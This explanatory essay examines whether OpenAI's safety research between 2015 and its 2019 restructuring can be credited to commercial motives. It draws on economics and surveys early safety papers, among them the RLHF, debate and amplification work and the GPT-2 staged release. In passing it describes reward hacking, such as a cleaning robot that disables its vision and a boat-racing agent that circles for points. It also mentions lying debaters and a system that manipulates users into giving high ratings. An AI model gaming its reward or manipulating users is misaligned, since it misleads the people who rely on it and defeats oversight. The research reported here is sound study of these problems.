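# OpenAI's Nonprofit Years and the 2019 Capped-Profit Restructuring as a Test of Why Its Safety Research Was Done

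## What could OpenAI's nonprofit years tell us about commercial motives?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity with donors and no shareholders. It announced its first investors in March 2019. During those three years and three months, some of its staff worked on AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them.

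The commercial explanation of AI safety research holds that the field grew because it served products, investors or expected revenue. OpenAI's nonprofit years look like a counterexample, since its researchers took up safety before the organisation had anyone to repay. The strength of the counterexample depends on which commercial motive the critic has in mind, and on whether the nonprofit lacked the products, investors or expected revenue behind it.

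Five dates matter for what follows.

- 11 December 2015. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever introduce OpenAI as a nonprofit research company. In this founding post OpenAI (2015) lists nine donors, among them Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon Web Services, who have together committed $1 billion.
- April 2018. OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of principles. The stated mission is to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefit all of humanity. The technology site The Next Web, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), covers it on 10 April.
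- 11 March 2019. OpenAI (2019) announces OpenAI LP, a partnership that can take investment and that now employs most of the staff. The original charity controls it.
- 22 July 2019. Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes the exclusive cloud provider, as OpenAI (2019) reports.
- 11 June 2020. OpenAI (2020) opens its language models to outside developers through a paid interface, the API. In September OpenAI (2020) calls this its "first commercial product".

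### What a nonprofit gives up

Under American law, a nonprofit may charge for its work, run a surplus and pay high salaries, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the non-distribution constraint in 1980. A university can be very rich and still satisfy it, because nobody owns shares in the university. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* points out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to a charitable purpose and not to "the private gain of any person".

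*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) uses a small model to explain why a founder would accept such a rule. A founder sells something at an agreed price and only afterwards decides how good to make it, and the buyer cannot enforce quality in court. Producing quality *q* costs the founder *c(q)*, and she also suffers a personal loss *b*, through guilt or a damaged reputation, for each unit of quality she withholds.

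If she owns the firm, she keeps every dollar she saves, so she raises quality only until the next unit costs *b*, or *c′(q) = b*. If she runs a nonprofit, she can take the savings only as perks, such as better offices or shorter days. A dollar of perks is worth only *d* to her, where *d* is less than one, so she raises quality until *d·c′(q) = b*. If *d* is one half, she stops when the next unit costs 2*b*, twice the owner's limit. Buyers, donors and employees who understand this will trust her more, and she gives up the profits in return for that trust.

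If *b* is zero, the owner and the nonprofit founder choose the same quality, because the nonprofit form weakens the reason to skimp but gives no reason to care about quality. So if OpenAI's researchers did good safety work in these years, its legal status alone cannot explain it. They must also have had a motive like *b*, perhaps conviction, curiosity or standing among peers. Hansmann explained nonprofits mainly by buyers' mistrust of sellers whose quality they cannot judge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) gives a larger role to purpose as a motive in its own right, which better fits a research laboratory with no customers.

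For OpenAI's staff, the constraint ruled out dividends, profits from selling shares, and stock options that rise with revenue. They still had salaries, reputations and the prospect of a job at a richer company, and the organisation still needed money for computers. In 2015 Brockman and Sutskever presented the lack of a financial payoff as an attraction, writing of the goal and structure, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." By March 2019 they wanted to offer "startup-like equity" to attract employees, so the rule had presumably begun to make hiring harder.

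Nonprofit researchers also respond to demand. In *Is Medicine an Ivory Tower?*, Bhattacharya and Packalen (2008) matched a database of 16 million biomedical publications, which they treat as largely nonprofit output, with figures on how many people had each disease. Using ageing and obesity as outside sources of change in those figures, they found that researchers shift toward diseases that are becoming more common. A nonprofit laboratory may therefore study the problems that future users will have without intending to sell to them. If a piece of OpenAI's early safety research later proved useful in a product, that would not show that the researchers had a product in mind.

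### Customers, investors and staff

People who call safety research commercial can mean at least three different things.

The commercial motive may be that customers need well-behaved products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this for a market where one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses. His example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears the cost of such accidents, and more safety training data makes them rarer, with diminishing returns. The businesses negotiate a fee with the supplier, so the supplier can earn more from a safer model even when nobody holds it responsible for accidents. In Tsoy's model, the competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's joint profit, while the supplier may invest too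 little because it collects only part of the benefit.

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, but much of what OpenAI's founders wrote about concerned catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that companies have weaker reasons to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or borne by third parties. Customer demand could explain research on rude or unreliable chatbots, but it does much less to explain research on systems that might one day escape human control.

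A different claim is that investors steer research, through the board, the budget or the wish to raise another round. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) come nearest to testing this in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities, and concluded that business incentives increasingly shape what the companies study. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or copyright. But the figure for the universities was 6%, a smaller gap than one would expect if investors were the main thing keeping company researchers away from these topics. The sample also starts in January 2020, ten months after OpenAI took investors, so it has no earlier OpenAI papers for comparison.

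Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that all three companies "move to the beat of the market" despite their differences. She points to the cost of building AI, which keeps them raising money. If she is right, the pressure comes from needing capital, and an organisation can need capital well before it has investors.

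The remaining possibility is that staff act on returns they expect later. A researcher at a nonprofit might choose work she thinks will be valuable, expecting to share in that value once the organisation changes form or she changes employer. Such expectations do influence research in the drug industry. *Market Size in Innovation*, a 2004 study by Acemoglu and Linn, used the ageing of the American baby boom to predict which drugs would gain buyers. A 1% rise in the potential market for a type of drug was associated with a 4 to 6% rise in new drugs containing ingredients never before sold in the United States. Allowing for the years between laboratory and approval, Acemoglu and Linn inferred that drug research responds to market changes 10 to 20 years ahead.

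The comparison with OpenAI is loose. Drug companies could predict the size of the middle-aged population from census data, and patents protected whatever they found. Nobody in 2016 had a comparable forecast for language models. In Acemoglu and Linn's simplest model, firms have no reason to start research early, because a rival will have improved on the invention by the time the market arrives. Early research becomes profitable only under the added assumption that research has diminishing returns within each period. Still, their result shows that research done before any revenue can be motivated by expected revenue.

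### What the 2019 boundary separates

These claims give different dates for the moment when commerce reached OpenAI.

| Supposed cause | When OpenAI first had it |
|---|---|
| Customers who pay for well-behaved systems | June 2020, though OpenAI announced plans to license technology in July 2019 |
| Investors who expect a return | March 2019, as far as the public knew |
| Staff hopes of a later payoff | No clear date; possible from the start |

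The restructuring of March 2019, which created OpenAI LP, bears directly only on the claim about investors, because OpenAI had no customers immediately before or after it. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the March announcement that day-to-day work would stay the same and that the company would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products". Four months later Brockman wrote that building a product "would mean changing our focus", and proposed licensing instead, with Microsoft as the preferred partner.

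That leaves fifteen months, from March 2019 to June 2020, in which OpenAI had investors but no product on sale. This interval could help separate the influence of investors from that of customers, but the July plan shortens it, because from then on the staff knew that someone would sell what they built.

It is even harder to tell when staff began hoping for a payoff, because the 2019 partnership with capped returns shows only when one became formally possible. Glaeser and Shleifer noted more generally that nonprofit status reassures people only if the founder cannot later convert the firm and keep the profits. They thought American law made the promise not to do so "pretty credible".

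OpenAI's official wording is also poor evidence of what people inside the organisation expected. Fortune (2026) found the goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the mission statements in OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017. The filings for 2018 and 2019 open with the same language, even though by the end of 2019 the charity controlled a partnership with outside investors. The phrase was not false, because the charity itself still had no owners.

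### The argument from timing

Set out in steps, the case for treating OpenAI as a counterexample runs roughly as follows.

1. If commercial motives produce AI safety research, an organisation without them should do little of it.
2. From December 2015 to March 2019 OpenAI had no investors and sold no products.
3. An organisation with no investors and no products has no commercial motives.
4. OpenAI did a substantial amount of safety research in those years.
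5. So commercial motives did not produce that research, and the commercial explanation fails.

The facts about investors and sales are firm, but they don't show that commercial motives were absent, because people can have commercial hopes and expectations before any money arrives. The argument's first premise is also stronger than most critics need, since a critic can hold that commerce produces most safety research and still accept that conviction produces some. Finally, the argument draws a conclusion about the whole field from one laboratory.

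In a clean test, the supposed cause would be absent, nobody would be acting in anticipation of it, no similar cause would be taking its place, and there would be enough cases to compare.

Economists have thought hardest about anticipation, because they often study policies that governments announce in advance. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, argue that researchers usually misstate the no-anticipation requirement. Taken literally, the standard formula only rules out the future changing the past, which no sensible causal model allows anyway. Researchers are actually worried that people will learn of a plan and adjust to it before it takes effect. For example, because Pennsylvania had already applied to expand Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes,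 insurers there appear to have changed their premiums before the federal government approved the expansion.

Their repair is to treat the plan, *P*, as an event of its own, which comes before the first measured outcome, *Y*₁. The requirement then becomes

$$E[Y_1^{p=1} \mid P=1] = E[Y_1^{p=0} \mid P=1]$$

This condition requires that, among those who made the plan, the average outcome before the change be what it would have been without the plan. For OpenAI, *Y*₁ is the safety research of the nonprofit period and *P* is the decision to look for investors. The relevant date is therefore the day the leaders began to plan for investors, which came before the public heard in March 2019. The Charter, published eleven months before that, contains a hint of such planning in the sentence "We anticipate needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission", although large donations would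 also have met that need.

Nonprofit funding might not have removed commercial motives, because a donor that is also a technology company might want much the same from a laboratory as an investor would. Two of the nine backers in 2015, Amazon Web Services and Infosys, were technology companies. Giving and investing were also closely linked in at least one other case, since Reid Hoffman was one of the 2015 donors and his charitable foundation was one of the 2019 investors. Brockman and Sutskever also wrote in the founding post that they expected "to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies".

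OpenAI is a single case, so we can't observe how its research would have developed without the new investors. The usual remedy is a comparison group. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) states the assumption this requires, called "parallel trends", which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the intervention. DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, is the obvious candidate, but it differed from OpenAI in much besides ownership. OpenAI was also changing in other ways. By its own account, it had decided to scale up much faster than planned because the most impressive systems used the most computing power. Any shift in its safety research after 2019 might come from the larger models as easily as from the new investors.

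### Starting and growing

The nonprofit years still provide some evidence. If OpenAI had done no safety research until March 2019 and a great deal afterwards, the claim that investors drive such research would have looked strong. Its safety research before 2019 therefore counts against the claim that investors had to be there first. It counts very little against the claim that staff hoped for a later payoff, because people with that hope would also start early.

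One example is enough to refute the claim that safety research cannot start without investors. But no number of early examples could show that commerce had no part in what happened next, because what starts a line of research may differ from what later keeps it funded or determines which parts of it flourish.

Commerce does seem to have played a part later. In June 2020, OpenAI explained its decision to sell access to its models partly by saying that this "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". From then on, safety work depended in part on sales, whatever the people doing it believed.

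Commercial motives may also have affected which safety work grew. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one (39%) concerned better ways of training systems on human feedback, one concerned building deliberately misaligned models to study them, and none concerned the safety of many AI systems interacting. The leading feedback technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system on people's judgments of its outputs. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed it for safety and that it also makes systems more helpful to users, which gives a company a second reason to fund it. Jessica Dai makes a stronger version of this argument in an essay on alignment, the branch of safety research that tries to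 get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

The pattern is consistent with commercial motives driving the growth, but it does not prove that they did. Researchers may have written so much about human feedback because it was working. Delaney and colleagues also deliberately left the values of employees and leaders out of their analysis. They acknowledged that reducing large-scale AI risk was among the founding motives of all three companies, but could not tell how such values would affect the choice between lines of research.

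## What safety research did OpenAI do before March 2019?

The argument from timing works only if OpenAI did substantial safety research before it took on investors. The main items are four technical papers, some promises in the Charter, a call for social scientists to join the field, and a decision to hold back a language model. Its staff also published other safety-related papers. For each item, it helps to know what its authors said they wanted at the time and whether anyone could have sold the result then.

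### An agenda written mostly at Google

In June 2016, when OpenAI was six months old, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine learning system can cause accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
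- Reward hacking: the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every object it handles.
- Safe exploration: the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in the office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

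Only one of the six authors, John Schulman, was based at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, a research group inside Google that, according to the paper, encouraged them to publish. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, and did a smaller part of his work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. Amodei joined OpenAI about a month after the paper appeared.

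The first paper in OpenAI's record is mostly the work of people employed by Google, a profit-making company, so safety research evidently did not need a nonprofit to start. Because Google encouraged the work, the paper can't serve as an example of research done away from commerce, though the encouragement doesn't show that Google had a commercial reason for it.

Amodei explained his reasons a year later in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He had found the existing AI safety community too abstract, with little that anyone could act on, while most machine learning researchers thought safety meant fearing malevolent machines. He wanted problems with a small version to test now and a large version to worry about later, such as distributional shift. The small version was a Google photo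 system that had seen mostly white faces in training and labelled a Black person a gorilla. The large version was an AGI that learns in a simulation and then breaks things in the real world.

After moving to OpenAI, Amodei found a case of reward hacking in a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

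Several of the listed research problems already affected companies selling products, though the list itself could not be sold. Amodei gave the example of a speech recogniser that works for American accents but fails on British or Indian ones. He and his colleagues proposed building a speech system that recognises when it is likely to be wrong, which they said "would obviously have practical value". They also warned that small accidents could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems, a worry that any seller of such systems would share. The overlap was deliberate, because they wanted safety problems that ordinary machine learning researchers would recognise as their own. A commercial laboratory might have chosen many of the same problems.

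### Learning a goal from comparisons

The paper with the largest later influence was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017), which described the method now called RLHF. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown were at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at Google's DeepMind.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. This works for Go, where a few lines of code can determine who has won, but it works badly for scrambling an egg, because nobody knows how to write that reward in code. Christiano and colleagues therefore had the computer learn the reward from people's judgments, in a loop of four steps.

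1. The agent acts in a game or a simulator, at first more or less at random.
2. The software picks pairs of short clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches both and marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment of behaviour a score, so that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
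4. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward model's score. Its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

The steps run at the same time, so the reward model keeps improving as the agent changes. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reward model's total scores for two clips, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

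If the two clips have equal totals, the chance is 50%. If the first clip scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Chess rating systems likewise use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Because people sometimes click the wrong button, the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which caps the predicted chance at 95%.

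The method used little human time. Contractors received a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. Each simulated robot task required 700 comparisons and each Atari video game 5,500, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human work. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true score. The seven Atari games were harder. Human feedback worked better than standard reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. On Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training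 run, so small differences between games may be due to chance.

The team then tried behaviour for which they had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. Another experiment showed why people have to keep making comparisons while the agent learns. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on forever.

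Christiano and colleagues cited recent worries about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and wrote that communicating people's real goals to agents would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". They also presented the work as a step towards practical uses of reinforcement learning. That July, Amodei likewise described it to Wiblin as a way both to solve tasks that researchers could not solve before and to specify goals more safely.

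The 2017 results, a backflipping stick figure and a middling Atari player, were not products anyone could have sold. Still, the team estimated that an Atari run needed about $25 of computing and about $36 of labour at the American minimum wage, and concluded that cutting the human time much further would save little, which would be useful to any future seller of AI systems. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and Christiano weighed its commercial effects in a 2023 retrospective, but in 2017 commercial use was only a possibility and no product depended on the method. Half the authors were from DeepMind, which again makes it hard to credit the work to OpenAI's legal form.

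### The Charter's safety clauses

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt that research. It said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. It also expected to publish less of its other research because of safety and security concerns, but to share more of its safety research.

Under the most unusual clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

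This would be a remarkable promise for a company with shareholders, because keeping it would mean they had to stop competing just as the potential rewards were about to become enormous. OpenAI gave up nothing by making it in 2018, since nobody was close to building AGI. The promise also let OpenAI judge which rivals counted as safety-conscious, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside, though the Charter was still on its website that June.

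The Charter also states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Someone who sincerely held that view could justify almost any amount of spending on larger systems.

### Questions that people can't judge

Learning from comparisons breaks down when the person can't tell which answer is better. Two OpenAI papers from 2018 tried to deal with this.

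Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to win debates in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question, give their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

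"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali sounds better to the judge. The Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration, but can follow a single line of argument to its end.

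Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the human with a program *H* that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Alone, it can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. With one helper supplying an answer to check, it can settle the larger class called NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to verify. With two debaters taking turns, a statement *q* counts as true if

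$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

The first debater can win if they have an opening move such that, whatever the opponent replies, they have a further move, and so on, until the judge agrees. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

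Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater splits that half again. For numbers of *n* binary digits, about *n* rounds narrow the dispute to a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues said these results are analogies, because human judges make mistakes and training may not find perfect play.

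Their one computer experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained an image classifier, which served as the judge, to recognise a digit from only four or six of its non-blank pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole digit then took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, one arguing for the true label and the other for a false one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest side wins, lie can change | Honest side wins, lie fixed in advance |
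|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The final column shows the version that Irving and colleagues meant to test. It was demanding for the honest side because they replayed each image with all nine false labels and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. With four pixels, making the liar commit to a label beforehand raised the honest side's share of wins by about 25 percentage points.

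The debaters were an untrained search procedure that tried 10,000 continuations for each move with full access to the judge, and the researchers had assigned one of them to be honest. The experiment shows that honesty was usually the winning strategy in this game, but not whether a system in training would discover that. The researchers also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, revealing a single pixel each. They reported that lying was extremely difficult once players knew the game, though they had only played informally. They worried more that human judges might believe what they wanted to hear.

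In October 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described a method called iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of the AI system, and combining the replies. The system then trains to imitate the combined answer directly. Once it has improved, the person and the improved copies can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

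One of the test problems was to find where a given item ends up after 40 repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. This splits into two easier problems, finding where the item is after 20 shuffles and then finding where an item starting from that position would be after another 20. The other four problems were also small puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points.

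The system learned these puzzles almost as fast as one that saw the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computing per question, and between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues said the experiments could not show whether people can break up real problems in this way.

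Both papers discussed usefulness first and then danger. The amplification paper warned that a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings. Irving and colleagues wanted debate to produce systems about as strong as those trained without safety measures, so that safe methods could compete with unsafe ones.

This research produced nothing OpenAI could sell. Ordinary software could already solve all the amplification puzzles, and a digit reader that sees six pixels is worse than one that sees the whole image. The imagined uses, such as designing a public transport system or managing the security of a large computer network, would have had paying customers, but the papers were a long way from them. If the researchers were motivated by expected revenue, they had chosen a slow way to earn it.

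### What Christiano said at the time

Christiano explained his reasons at length that same October in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He gave it before OpenAI had announced any investors and before any product used his method, so hindsight can't have influenced his account.

He began from a utilitarian concern for the very large number of people who might live in the future. As machines take over more decisions, he argued, the world could end up serving whatever goals are easiest to train into them. His examples of bad goals were mostly commercial, such as making profits and getting people to click buttons or spend time on websites. He said that competitive pressure was, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem", because nobody can go slowly when others are going fast. He then softened this a little, saying that even without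 competition people would want the benefits quickly, and perhaps a third of the problem would remain.

Christiano saw a tension between building the most effective AI and building AI that reliably does what people want. Developers could agree to accept less effective systems, or researchers could find methods that remove the trade-off, as he was trying to do. If he succeeded, his methods would by design appeal to companies, because they would reduce performance little or not at all. So a researcher could have written the same paper either to help OpenAI sell things or out of fear of competition between companies.

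He also explained why a safety researcher would want to work at OpenAI. He said that developing the techniques required decent machine learning colleagues, but not being at the very front of the field. Getting a powerful system built with those techniques, he thought, required people inside the project who had made alignment their career. Amodei had made a similar point to Wiblin, saying OpenAI generally believed that one must be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety.

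Christiano admitted that many machine learning researchers thought alignment would be solved in the normal course of building AI, and that some asked why he called it safety. He was happy to call it "doing AI reasonably well". That concession makes it harder to distinguish his work from ordinary product improvement.

As testimony about motives, this is good evidence. The reasoning is detailed and specific, and some of it would have been an odd way to promote an employer about to seek investors. But Christiano was speaking publicly, as an employee, to an organisation that encourages people to enter this career. He could vouch only for his own reasons, not those of the managers who paid him. Amodei was equally direct in 2017 when Wiblin asked what would happen if OpenAI built a very profitable AI: "Personally, I've no interest in getting rich from AGI." Both men described something close to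 the personal motive that Glaeser and Shleifer's model requires.

### February 2019

On 19 February 2019, in the last month of the nonprofit period, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Debate depends on human judges, and nobody knew how good they were. AI systems could not yet hold a real debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters too. That would let researchers study the human side of the problem in the meantime.

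Irving and Askell suspected that debate might work only above some threshold of judge quality. With a good judge, it would expose errors and add to the judge's reasoning, but with a judge who readily accepts arguments that flatter a prejudice, it could make the prejudice worse, and the winning debater might be quite malicious. They stressed that this was only an intuition and needed to be tested by experiment. In a companion post, they wrote that OpenAI was just starting this research and was hiring social scientists for it. The paper reports no results and offers nothing to sell, which makes it the hardest of these items to explain by expected revenue.

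The GPT-2 announcement, five days earlier, is much easier to explain that way. GPT-2 was a language model, a system that learns to predict the next word of a text. It had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and was trained on eight million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model and release a much smaller one, because people might use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The danger was human misuse, whereas the earlier papers dealt with systems that pursue the wrong goals. OpenAI quoted its Charter's warning that it expected to publish less. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, so the aim was to buy time for discussion.

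The decision drew immediate criticism. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching organisation fast.ai, presented a case for releasing the model, saying that this side of the question had received little thought. It did not say that OpenAI was wrong.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones with outside partners who were studying misuse. That August, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the delays gave researchers time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. In November OpenAI published the full model, partly to help people detect its output.

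Unlike the papers, GPT-2 had obvious commercial uses, and OpenAI itself listed writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition. A commercial motive for withholding the full model is a reasonable suspicion. A laboratory that planned to sell language models would also have wanted to keep its best one private, and the GPT-2 announcement came 25 days before the one about investors. But OpenAI gave the full model away nine months later, when it had investors and a partnership with Microsoft, so the delay did not protect any sales of GPT-2. It may have mattered more as a precedent for the newer models that OpenAI later sold through the API. Fear of misuse and hope of revenue would both have favoured holding GPT-2 back in February, so the decision alone is not evidence for one motive over the other.

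### How much of OpenAI this was

The best figures for the early period come from Amodei, who said OpenAI had about 55 staff in July 2017. The safety team was him and Christiano, with a third person due to join within weeks. He estimated that "three or four people" were doing technical safety work, which is 5 to 7% of the staff.

He said most colleagues thought the issues were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet. When he and Christiano showed them the paper on human preferences, some said they now saw how safety work could be done, and others said it was ordinary machine learning with no visible connection to AGI.

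Most of OpenAI worked on making AI more capable, especially at games. Universe, the project that supplied the boat race, connected learning programs to thousands of browser games, and OpenAI was scaling it back by mid-2017. Jack Clark (2018), testifying before Congress for OpenAI in April 2018, said much of its research was "about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities". His list of its contributions included a system that beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2 and ended with AI safety. In July 2018, OpenAI's robotics group showed a robot hand that had learned in simulation to turn a block in its fingers.

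By March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 staff. No public count of its safety team exists for that date, so the team's size has to be estimated from the author lists of the main papers.

| Work | Authors | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Five accident problems, 2016 (Amodei and colleagues) | 6 | 1 |
| Learning from comparisons, 2017 (Christiano and colleagues) | 6 | 3 |
| Debate, 2018 (Irving and colleagues) | 3 | 3 |
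| Amplification, 2018 (Christiano and colleagues) | 3 | 3 |
| Social scientists, 2019 (Irving and Askell) | 2 | 2 |

Amodei and Christiano wrote or co-wrote the first four. Seven people from OpenAI contributed to the five: Amodei, Christiano, Schulman, Brown, Irving, Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who did his part of the amplification work while at OpenAI. Counting everyone originally credited on the GPT-2 announcement would bring the total to 13, but several of them, including Sutskever, were credited mainly because they had built the model or ran the laboratory.

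Not all seven worked on safety full-time or stayed throughout, and the team must have included people whose work appeared in other papers or came out later. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast on alignment research, Christiano went on to run a language model alignment team at OpenAI. A share of 5 to 10% in March 2019 seems a fair guess.

Amodei said he was looking for more people and that he was short of very strong machine learning researchers, not people who cared about safety, so the team's small size doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's leaders cared little. Headcount also doesn't measure importance, since the work of three OpenAI employees and three DeepMind employees in 2017 grew into the largest single category in Delaney and colleagues' later count of company safety papers.

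So the argument is right that OpenAI did a substantial amount of safety research if "substantial" refers to the research's influence, but wrong if it refers to the share of OpenAI's people who worked on it. Influence matters more for judging whether the early safety work was only for show, while headcount matters more for judging what the organisation was mainly for.

Other gaps are harder to fill. OpenAI published no budget by team, so outsiders can't tell how much it spent on safety or what other work that spending might have displaced. The papers record the aims that researchers were willing to print and leave out any projects that managers turned down. They also can't show what Amodei and Christiano would have done elsewhere, although Amodei's year at Google suggests that he would have done much the same. A donor who cared about safety could also have influenced the work, just as an investor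 who cared about products could, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, gave OpenAI a large grant in 2017.

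## Who funded the nonprofit, and what did they get in return?

Open Philanthropy's grant was one of several sources of money during OpenAI's nonprofit period. None of the funders bought shares, because OpenAI had none to sell, but funders and staff can still want something in return.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning the charity's mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Both sides released old emails that helped their case, and a web compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, reproduces many of them. The selection is partial, but people writing in 2015 and 2016 did not know that a jury would read their emails. The tax filings are a better guide to sums of money than emails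 or testimony.

### The billion dollars

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared to Google and Facebook, and proposed announcing $1 billion. He added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The founding post gave the $1 billion figure, though OpenAI expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, according to Gadgets 360's *Microsoft Partners With Elon Musk-Backed Startup OpenAI* (2016).

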